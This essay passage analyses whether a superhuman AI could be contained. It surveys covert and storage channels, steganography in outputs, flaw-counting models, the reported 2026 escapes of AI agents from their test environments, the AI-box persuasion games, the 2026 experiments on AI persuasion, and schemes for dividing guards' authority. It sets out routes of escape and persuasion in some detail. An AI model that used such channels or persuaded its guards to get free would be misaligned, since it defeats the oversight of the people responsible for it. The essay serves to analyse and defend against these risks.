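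The premise about specifications is, if anything, too weak, because a container can match its specification perfectly and still leak. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls proving that an experimental kernel (the core of an operating system) obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules meant to keep secret data from users without clearance. He had just finished the proof when the kernel's designer explained how a program with access to secrets could signal to one without it by using up the disk quota, which the second program could detect. Millen's proof was correct, but the model did not cover signals sent through the disk quota.

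### Lampson's confinement problem

The study of such leaks goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. A leak is harder to complain about than a wrong answer because it generally leaves no evidence. Lampson wanted rules that would confine any program, even if they stopped some harmless ones from working. Such rules don't require anyone to predict what a program will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

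He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use storage that the operating system maintains. The program writes something there, such as a temporary file, and an outsider reads it.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, which its owner must see and which could encode some of the customer's data. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting it to zero takes more drastic measures.
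- *Covert channels* are not meant to carry information at all. A program that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can observe the changes.

Later researchers, as Millen notes, came to count storage channels as covert too.

Lampson pointed out that the effect on the machine's speed can be tiny. As long as it is not zero, a suitable code can get a message through the noise reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

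Butler Lampson noted that a confined program could not leak anything if it were forbidden to call any other program. He called this total isolation and thought it quite impractical. Ordinary programs constantly call the operating system, to open a file or fetch a page of memory, and his examples showed that even innocent-looking calls could leak information. A useful program therefore needs an operating system that the customer can trust to block every channel. The number of channels, he wrote, is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so in theory someone could list and close them all. But he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contained only those he had thought of.

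Lampson proposed masking for the channels that remain. The customer decides in advance how the program's bill and use of the machine will appear from outside, and the operating system enforces this by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations. An observer then learns only what the customer chose to show. Lampson considered this conceptually straightforward but thought it might use a lot of computing resources. For customers who could accept a small leak, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels could carry, which would use fewer resources.

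Much of this carries over to AI, but Lampson's program had an owner waiting outside for its signals, and Millen says that exploiting a covert channel requires a cooperating program at the receiving end. An AI without outside help has no such partner unless its keepers run other copies of it nearby or a person starts to listen. If it varies the load on its processor to send a signal and nobody decodes the signal, little has escaped. An AI trying to control other machines also needs something at the receiving end to act on the bits it sends.

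### Narrowing a leak and closing it

Covert channels persist because they are side effects of things that people want computers to do. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) give the example of a payroll database in which a low-clearance program asks a high-clearance program to calculate an employee's pay, then waits for confirmation before resetting the record of hours worked. The high-clearance program can send information to the low-clearance one by varying how long it takes to confirm. Removing the confirmation closes the channel, but then the low-clearance program cannot tell whether its request arrived, and it may reset the hours before the pay has been calculated. Keeping old versions of the record helps until the computer runs out of room for them. Moskowitz and Kang hypothesized that designers can never totally eliminate covert channels from many practical systems of this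 kind.

Steven Lipner reached a similar judgement in 1975 in his comment on the confinement problem. According to a Purdue University lecture on the comment, he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". One remedy would be to show each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system.

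Slowing a channel is easier than closing it. Millen describes a system with an adjustable setting that adds a few milliseconds to every request a program makes, so its operators can reduce the leak as much as they like if they can tolerate the delay. Another technique, called fuzzy time, makes the computer's clock slightly and randomly wrong, which makes it harder for programs to use time to signal.

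Slowing a covert channel can make it impractical for an AI to copy itself out, but does almost nothing to stop short messages. If the AI's stored program fills one terabyte and the channel carries one bit per second, copying the whole program would take about 250,000 years. A 512-bit encryption key, Millen's example, would take less than nine minutes, and a prearranged yes or no would take one second.

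Moskowitz and Kang make this precise with a channel whose capacity is zero. Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably over the long run. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, and the capacity is

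C = lim *n* / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as *n* → ∞.

Yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, a 30-bit message takes about 12 days and a 50-bit message nearly 36,000 years. A keeper who knew only that the capacity was zero might wrongly conclude that no message could get out. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed judging a channel partly by how well it carries a short message.

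Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought their colleagues had given up too soon. The American defence department's standards at the time suggested that a leak of less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Proctor and Neumann doubted that security officers cared about how quickly secrets leaked rather than whether they leaked at all. Even a channel that noise reduced to a millionth of a bit per second would carry the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days.

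They also described a design with no covert channels, in which each level of secrecy has its own computers, the levels are not connected, and people carry data between them by hand. This is inconvenient because nothing that involves two levels can be automated, and complicated manual procedures make mistakes more likely. They thought a more practical system could keep the processors separate and share only specially designed disks and network devices. According to Millen, nobody ever built it, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up the comfortable belief that it was impossible.

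Their work matters for AI because many covert channels come from sharing. The systems these researchers studied had to serve users with different clearances on one machine, quickly and without losing their data. Keepers could remove every channel that depends on a shared disk or processor by giving an AI its own machine and accepting that it would run slowly. They would still have to deal with physical emissions such as heat and radio waves, and with Lampson's legitimate channel, because the AI's answers are the reason for running it. Separate hardware can't stop an AI from hiding information in those answers. Millen mentions the standard example, a message in the least significant bits of a picture, where no viewer would notice the change.

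### How much an AI could infer from its inputs

Keepers can also restrict what information the AI receives. An AI that had never heard of people or operating systems would seem to have trouble exploiting either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, challenged this idea in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each change carries one bit. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and resumes ten years later.

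The messages are successive frames of a moving picture from a world with different physics. Researchers work out much of that physics within the first few frames. Their descendants realise that they live in a simulation on the senders' computer. Much later, they persuade the senders to give them network access, and then they take over. For the senders, all of this takes three days. Humanity represents the AI in this story, and the senders represent keepers who never realise how much cleverer and faster their captives are.

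Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He concedes that inference has a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he says people assume this limit must be near human performance, when it may be enormously higher. Repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly, so thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person from eight billion if each answer splits the remaining candidates evenly.

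The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, accepts that the first few frames of a video of a falling apple would teach an AI a great deal, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions. But titotal objects that the returns diminish quickly, because the two-thousandth frame contains almost nothing that the earlier ones did not, and that the AI could not work out even the law of gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with billions of times as much. An AI that saw the apples fall side by side without drawing together would have evidence against the idea that masses attract, unless it guessed that an unseen object as large as the Earth lay below the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction with a 160-kilogram ball and a purpose-built balance protected from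 draughts, and no amount of thought about ordinary video can replace that experiment. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without any real gravity.

Part of this dispute is about wording. Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would consider relativity as one hypothesis, while titotal argues against a reading in which the AI thinks it fairly likely, and admits that other readings exist. Titotal seems right that an AI, however intelligent, cannot infer a fact from data that have no connection with it, and Yudkowsky says the same. This limit matters more for containers than for physics, because the laws of physics may be short enough to guess, but an AI cannot deduce from them which mistake a particular programmer made. It has to observe something that the mistake affects. The people in the story also need far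 more than a few frames to escape. They do so after a very long exchange in which the senders teach them a language and answer their messages.

Withholding data from an AI has limited use as a defence, though. Today's leading systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, including textbooks on computer security, and titotal doubts that any real AGI would be nearly as restricted as the one in the example. Anyone who wanted an ignorant AI would have to train it differently from the start and give up most of the questions they could usefully ask it.

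### Whether the flaws run out

An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for all of them. Security researchers often cite this asymmetry, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains, in discussing work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. If both sides keep investing, the attacker may gain at first, but the defender eventually benefits because fewer flaws remain to be found.

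A simple calculation shows how the two facts fit together. Suppose that a container has *n* flaws, that each of them would be enough for an escape, that the keepers find and fix each one with probability *d*, and that the AI finds each one with probability *a*, all independently. The chance that the AI finds at least one flaw that the keepers missed is

P = 1 − [1 − *a*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ.

A superhuman AI might find every flaw, in which case *a* = 1 and P = 1 − *d*ⁿ. If there are a hundred flaws and the keepers have a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, the AI has about a 63 per cent chance of escaping. That falls to just under 10 per cent if there are only ten flaws, or if the keepers' chance of catching each of the hundred rises to 99.9 per cent. Once the AI can find every flaw, making it cleverer does not change P in this model. P then depends on how simple the container is and how thoroughly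 the keepers have searched it.

The model understates the risk in one important respect. It treats missing a flaw as a matter of chance, but people miss some flaws because they have never thought of that kind of flaw. For those, *d* is zero however long they search. Lampson could list only the channels he thought of, and a strongly superhuman AI might think of others. The model also overstates the risk in another respect, because a single flaw seldom breaches a container that has several layers.

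Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Mozilla searched its Firefox browser for security flaws with two of Anthropic's models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security-related fixes, and a later one with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers could exploit before the software's makers know of it.) In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects finite and says that defenders can at last find them all. Mozilla also reported finding no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. On the other hand, the more capable model found these flaws in a product that skilled people had examined for two decades and that another model had just searched. A search that finds nothing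 therefore shows only that the searcher can find no more flaws.

Speed also matters in finding flaws if the system keeps changing or repairs take time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models mathematically how attackers and defenders compete. In its baseline case, the number of attacks in progress grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at an effective 0.20. The defenders are faster on both counts, and the expected total number of exploits is 34. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises attack growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. Patching is still faster than attack growth, but discovery is now slower, and the expected total has no upper bound. So a working defence could fail even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally. Unlike a browser company, an AI's keepers can stop changing the container and leave the AI switched off until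 they have finished searching the container for flaws.

### What software can reach

An AI that exploits a flaw to gain complete control of its computer can still do only what that computer can physically do, which may be a great deal or very little. Software cannot add a transmitter to a machine that lacks one. It may be able to make the machine's circuits radiate faintly, but that signal is useless if it fades below the background noise before it reaches a receiver.

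A layered container is stronger than a count of its bugs suggests, because the AI would need a chain of flaws leading from its own program to the outside world, and engineers can break that chain in places where no software can reconnect it. They may forget a component or fail to notice that two devices affect each other, as the model in Millen's proof left out the disk quota. But these are errors about known physics, and people can look for them with instruments.

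Bloom and Multicore list unknown physics among the speculative ways out, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the AI's intelligence. There would have to be an unknown effect that an ordinary circuit can trigger, at the modest energies that physicists have studied most thoroughly. The effect would also have to reach through walls and produce something useful on the other side. The AI would have to discover it using only its own hardware for experiments, and titotal's argument about the apples applies to that search as well. Unknown physics may still worry someone who wants certainty, but anyone who accepts a small risk could reasonably worry far more about a forgotten cable.

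The argument from flaws has force because keepers do not know which of their beliefs about the container are false, and a superhuman AI would be better placed than anyone to find out. Mathematical proofs about software can reduce that uncertainty, but only where their assumptions hold. The argument is therefore strong against complicated containers with many connections. It is much weaker against a simple container with hardly any, where the AI would have to act through the people in the room or the answers they take out.

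### The escapes of 2026

The Indian Express' *AI's dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?* notes that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported in 2026 that AI agents had got out of their test environments. Observers soon disagreed about what this meant for containment.

Many cybersecurity practitioners blamed the incidents on companies neglecting basic precautions that other industries have taken for decades, and thought they showed nothing new about AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan partly agree. In their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they write that known methods would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. But they say that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and takes more than applying thirty-year-old security methods. They think that keeping control as agents improve will require research,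 tools that make existing techniques usable, and organisations that adopt them. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with that investment in place, and think that an extra dollar spent on control is likely to do more good than one spent on alignment.

They concede that they were once too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This counts against any argument that containment will work because good methods exist. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says he thinks new software and hardware could make escapes harder, and his own group has published work on this. But he also asks how anyone can ensure that companies use such mechanisms, and he warns that the public cannot fully check the companies' accounts of what happened.

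Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was more pessimistic. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reports that he told a conference in August 2026 that people would not keep control of such systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape". He sees the incidents as part of a trend in which AI systems become harder to anticipate as they become more capable, and he wants developers to align AI by making it care about people. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, who were on stage with him, were less alarmed. Li asked for science in place of science fiction, and Ng complained that people were using predictions of disaster to discourage open research. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) assesses other people's arguments, a sign that the question had spread well beyond AI safety.

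Hinton is probably right about outthinking, but not every container depends on it. A guard who tries to predict the AI's next move has to keep up with the AI, but leaving out a network cable requires no such prediction. His remark is therefore a stronger objection to clever monitoring than to crude isolation. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism is also limited, because they forecast a contest between improving agents and improving defences, which does not cover a system that far exceeds everyone at security. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their earlier work, they regard "superintelligent" AI as an incoherent idea in its usual form and left it out of their account of how people would stay in control.

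None of the incidents tested a container built to hold a strongly superhuman AI. A weak container that failed against a weaker AI would presumably fail against a stronger one too, but its failure gives no information about a container with fewer parts, no shared machines and a much more patient owner. A long record of success would not settle the matter either. If a container held every model of 2026 for ten years, its keepers would know that it had no flaw those models could find and use, but they would not know whether it had flaws that only a more capable AI could find.

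## Persuading the people who guard the AI

A simple container with few connections gives the AI few technical flaws to exploit, but somebody still has to read what the AI writes. If that person can release the AI, or can influence someone who can, the AI may be able to escape by persuading them, without exploiting a flaw in the container.

### Vinge's fast prisoner

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that such a prisoner, over some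 years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

If an AI thinks a million times faster than its guards, it experiences about 2,740 years in one of their days. But the conversation still runs at the guards' speed. A guard who takes a minute to reply leaves the AI waiting for what it experiences as nearly two years, and after a full day the AI has received only a day's worth of messages. It therefore has plenty of time to plan but very little evidence about whether its plans work. If it misjudges what would sway a guard, centuries of further thought may not correct the mistake.

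Besides speed, the argument requires that some message would free the prisoner if the keepers acted on it, that the prisoner knows enough about them to find it, and that they are willing to act on advice whose consequences they don't fully understand. Whether keepers should follow advice that looks good is a problem about the AI's answers in general. The narrower question here is whether an AI could talk a keeper into breaking the rules.

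Vinge called superhuman speed alone "weak superhumanity" and thought another kind mattered more. He guessed that a mind with only this advantage would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. To show the limits of speed, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The comparison slightly weakens his own example, because a person who thinks very fast might also never find an argument beyond human reach. That person could still prepare the best argument a human could find and an answer to every objection. A strongly superhuman AI would presumably do better.

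### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky began using human players to test whether an AI could persuade its guard to let it out. His website presents the debate as a dialogue. One speaker insists that they could always say no, whatever an AI said. The other replies that a mind far above the human level would make them want to say yes, and offers to play the AI in a private text chat. If the guard holds out for at least two hours, the AI player pays $10.

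He played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and he wrote a full set of rules after the second game.

Under these rules the AI player may say anything within the game, but may not bribe or threaten the guard in real life. The guard has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. The guard must keep talking until time is up but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. A single guard has the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult friends. The AI player also reports the results of any test the guard runs, so if the guard demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one that works within the game.

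The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky explains that people who don't know what happened to the guard can't convince themselves that it wouldn't have happened to them. He has not published his conversations.

The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky on three more games, with up to $5,000 at stake. He won one, lost two and then stopped, which makes his full record three wins and two losses. Bloom and Multicore's article on LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes another 26 games, in which Justin Corwin played the AI. Corwin set no time limit and approached his guards, whereas Yudkowsky's guards had approached him. Corwin won many but not all of his games, and the article gives no exact score.

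Others have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the guard, so the two wins support opposite sides. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a guard's account of a later defeat. Some readers responded by offering to bet large sums that they would not lose.

*I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* reports the oddest result. The AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to a guard who behaved like a bureaucracy. The guard kept replying that a proposal was illegal or that he had to consult somebody else first, and everything took three times as long. The AI never got out of the box, but it did get access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, continuous video from people's phones, and permission to release nanobots into the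 atmosphere. The guard won under the rules of the game, but few people would call that AI contained. Whether it had escaped depends on whether the guard understood what those permissions would lead to.

### What the games can support

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are weak evidence of how often guards give way. Even if the games were a random sample, which they were not, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky came to accept only guards who advocated boxing as a strategy and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. Their confidence makes his wins more impressive, but they also had an unusual interest in his ideas. Nobody knows how many other games went unreported.

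The games are better evidence against the claim that a text conversation could never change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to refuse. A single genuine win would refute it. But the secrecy rule prevents outsiders from checking whether a win was genuine, so they have to trust both players. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

His losses are even weaker evidence about a superhuman AI, because a human was playing the AI. But the rules gave that human some superhuman advantages, such as cures that worked on demand, whereas a real guard could send a cure to a laboratory for testing.

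Real guards would also have different motives from players, and commenters under *AI Box Role Plays* disagreed about the effect. One thought a real guard should be harder to persuade because the consequences would be real. Another answered that a player who wants to win can ignore the consequences within the game, while a real guard might open the box if that seemed better than keeping it closed. Both points are plausible, and the games cannot show which matters more.

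### AI systems against expert persuaders

There is now much better evidence about how well AI systems persuade people, although not about guards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

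The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected and professional groups. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows the change each group produced relative to the control group, and how far the AI systems exceeded it.

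| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used about half as many checkable claims again, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. (The last row compares them only with the AI in the same study. On that basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

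Holding the AI to roughly human message length and speed did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. The AI seems to have won by supplying more material, and the evidence does not suggest that it had found a special way to control people.

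In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### From an opinion to a broken rule

A guard would be in a very different position from these participants. Nobody had warned the participants about their partner or given them a rule to keep, and they could change their opinion of a policy without consequence. A guard would know that the other party was an AI, would have been told to expect attempts at persuasion, and would be responsible for whatever followed. Shifting the participants' average agreement by 13 points is a much smaller effect than getting a guard to do something they had promised never to do.

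Averages understate how much some people's views changed. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. A container with one guard fails if that guard is one of the people who change their mind. But supporting a policy after a fourteen-minute chat is a much smaller change than agreeing to release an AI.

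The experiment could also understate an AI's chances of persuading a guard. Hackenburg and colleagues tested current models in short conversations with strangers, whereas a strongly superhuman AI might talk to the same guard every working day for years and learn what that guard worries about. Their figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on such an AI's chances.

The findings on accuracy are more directly worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Judging whether an AI is telling the truth is a large part of a guard's job, and these participants were very bad at it.

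The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A rule that the guard must confirm any release after several months away from the AI might take advantage of this. It would not help with a decision that takes effect at once, and nobody yet knows how far repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

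### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They think few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. In many other tasks, they think, success depends partly on chance that no amount of skill removes, and trained people are already close to the limit. They add that AI would be much easier to control if superhuman persuasion turned out to be an unfounded worry.

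If this meant a ceiling on all persuasion just above the level of skilled humans, the 2026 results would be strong evidence against it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in their first two studies. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI systems averaged 13.9. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, did less well in a different kind of contest in *This House Debates AI*, winning 51.2 per cent of its debates against 20 experienced debaters.

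But the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to evidence of this sort. They criticised an earlier evaluation in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. The evidence doesn't support this for persuasion, since nobody in these experiments was asked to do something clearly against their own interests. Forecasting is not settled either. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead, with parity likely within about six months, but parity would not refute a prediction that AI won't meaningfully *outperform* trained people.

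The result for the slowed AI gives some support to the idea of a ceiling on persuasion. Per word, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, as we would expect if the best humans were already close to the limit of what a short message can do. But that limit would be little comfort to a keeper whose AI can write as much as it likes. The result also covers only the models of 2026, so it doesn't rule out a far more capable AI choosing better words.

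A limit on how far people can be persuaded to knowingly act against their own interests would also protect containment less than it first appears. It would not stop guards from coming to believe, perhaps very wrongly, that releasing the AI is best for everyone, themselves included.

### Guards who cannot open the door

Keepers can avoid relying on any guard's firmness by dividing the guards' roles. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* proposed that anyone able to free the AI should have no direct contact with it. The AI would then have to persuade someone who reads its messages to persuade someone who can free it, and that second person could ask questions and take time to think.

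However, the people who decide know the AI only at second hand, so they may also refuse things they should allow. It is also hard to make sure that the readers really lack power. Yudkowsky points out that with lax security, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. A reader who can carry out the AI's suggestions can also cause an escape without a key, as the hospital databases in the lost game illustrate.

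Another remedy is to divide the authority to release the AI among several guards. Suppose each of three guards has a 10 per cent chance of giving way, independently of the others. If the lock opens only when all three turn their keys, the chance of release is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If the rules require all three to agree but any one of them can physically open the lock, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, which is worse than with one guard. So the hardware has to enforce the agreement. Yudkowsky suggested games with both kinds of committee but said he had no time to run them.

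Independence is the doubtful part of this calculation. An argument that persuades one guard may persuade the others too. Let *q* be the chance that the AI finds an argument that works on everyone, *p* the chance that it otherwise persuades any one guard, and *k* the number of guards. The chance of release is then

P = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.05, *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, this is about 5.1 per cent. Ten guards would lower it only to 5.0 per cent. Choosing guards with different backgrounds might reduce *q*, although the AI kept its lead over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and on all ten policies.

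Committees are slow and expensive too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having people approve every action an AI takes usually removes much of the benefit of automation. The reviewers then start approving everything without much thought, or the project loses to a less careful competitor. A committee that meets only to consider releasing the AI would cost far less, but it would not check the daily messages.

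Keepers can also restrict the AI's messages. The strictest version allows only a few fixed answers. A milder one is the limit that eliminated the AI's lead over the debaters, about 51 words every 92 seconds. An AI that thought a million times faster than people would still have nearly three years of its own time to compose each message, so the limit would hardly affect how carefully it could choose its words. The limit also makes the AI less useful. Participants who talked to the slowed AI rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, because the facts that made the unrestricted AI so persuasive were also what people learned from it.

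## The conflict between safe isolation and useful answers

Many critics think a container can be safe or useful, but not both. An AI that affects nothing outside its container is no more useful than the machine buried in concrete. Once people use it, its answers affect the outside world, and an AI with its own aims can choose answers that serve them.

Using an AI almost certainly means letting it affect something. It is less certain how much an AI could do through a given channel. A channel that carries one "yes" or "no" a year is very different from one that carries blueprints.

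### Chalmers and the leakproof world

David Chalmers at first presented confinement more hopefully. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, describes his proposal to let AI evolve inside simulated worlds that people create and monitor. He thought this was both the most plausible route to greatly superhuman intelligence and the safest. One of his rules was "no red pills", meaning that nothing an AI did inside its world should be able to take it outside. The name comes from the pill in *The Matrix* that gets people out of a simulation.

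By 2010 Chalmers had come to the view, which Yampolskiy cites, that a truly leakproof system is impossible or at least pointless. To be useful or even interesting, an AI has to affect people somehow. At a minimum they have to observe it, and that lets information pass from its world into theirs. The observers can also let the AI out, and many of the benefits they hope for would come from doing so. Chalmers thought that an AI far above the human level could work out what would make them do it. Even without talking to them, an AI that had read human texts could behave inside its own world in ways that would lead them to release it.

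Keepers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They would have to avoid talking to the AI, keep human writing away from it, and remove any oddities that might reveal that its world was designed. Chalmers doubted that even this would be enough, because the AI might notice hints the designers had missed. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

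This conclusion goes well beyond the point about observation. Observing an AI lets some information out, but how much depends on how people observe it. Keepers who watch a virtual civilisation in detail give its inhabitants many ways to impress them. If they learn only whether anyone inside has proved a particular theorem, they receive one bit. Chalmers's argument that escape is almost certain works only if the channel can carry a message that would persuade the keepers.

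He also still saw a use for virtual worlds. He thought people could reasonably expect an initial period in which they could observe early systems without giving them control. They could then release well-behaved systems in stages, starting with limited communication. If they disliked what they saw, they could leave the systems isolated and slow the simulation down. He was more reluctant to switch it off, because he thought that would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious.

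### People as the AI's hands

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone letting the AI out. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, which accompanies their 2025 book on superintelligence, they imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Her employers want the AI to invent technology that no human could. To build it, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, so the AI can effectively act in the physical world through her.

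They complain that people often take this to mean that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think it probably could, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose the container has no flaws and everyone follows the rules. Alice asks for a cheap industrial catalyst, her colleagues review the design, a committee approves it, and a factory makes it. If the catalyst also does something that the AI wanted and nobody thought to test for, the AI has escaped, even if everything it told them about the catalyst was true.

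An AI's answers can be dangerous even if the AI is not hostile. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of people who ask an AI to design a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the design would make nuclear weapons easier to build. In his earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do, and so warn them of a danger they had not asked about. An oracle that cares only about accuracy has no reason to give such a warning.

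Accurate answers can also make people dependent on the AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. This could happen even if each decision to follow its advice was sensible at the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing about inventions that people can neither understand nor test thoroughly. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick us. Their claim that people lose the safety of a box once they let the AI affect the world at all is much less convincing. If Alice may do nothing with an answer except multiply two numbers and report whether the product is correct, the AI can do little through her.

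*On Controllability of AI* makes the related claim that an AI's positive and negative impact both correlate strongly with its capability. This is plausible across different AIs, since a more capable system can do more good and more harm. But it doesn't follow that benefit and harm must rise together when the keepers of a single AI change what they ask it and what they do with its answers. That depends on how much choice each question leaves the AI.

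### Answers that are cheap to check

Suppose keepers ask an AI for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, smaller factor first. If the number is well chosen, no known method could find the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check them in a moment. Only one answer passes the check, so the AI can give or withhold that answer but can't hide a message in it, even though it is hundreds of digits long. Factoring the number may still do harm, for instance by breaking somebody's encryption, but the keepers accepted that risk when they chose the number.

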